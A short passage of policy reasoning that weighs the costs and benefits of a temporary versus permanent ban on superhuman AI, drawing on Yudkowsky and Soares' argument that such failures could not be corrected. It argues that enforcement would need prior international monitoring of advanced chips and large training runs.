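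If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, c would be close to zero for superhuman AI, since nobody could correct the failure. H would be enormous even if the probability of failure were small. V may also be enormous, because such a system might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. A temporary ban gives up much less than a permanent one, because it only delays most of those benefits, although patients who died in the meantime would miss them.

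That makes enforceability the hardest condition to meet. If only the careful developers stopped, a ban might prevent little of the harm and could leave the most careless developer in the lead. Governments that want the option of stopping superhuman AI would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to monitor advanced chips and large training runs. They could build that monitoring before deciding whether a ban is necessary, and it would also help them notice failures that they can still correct.
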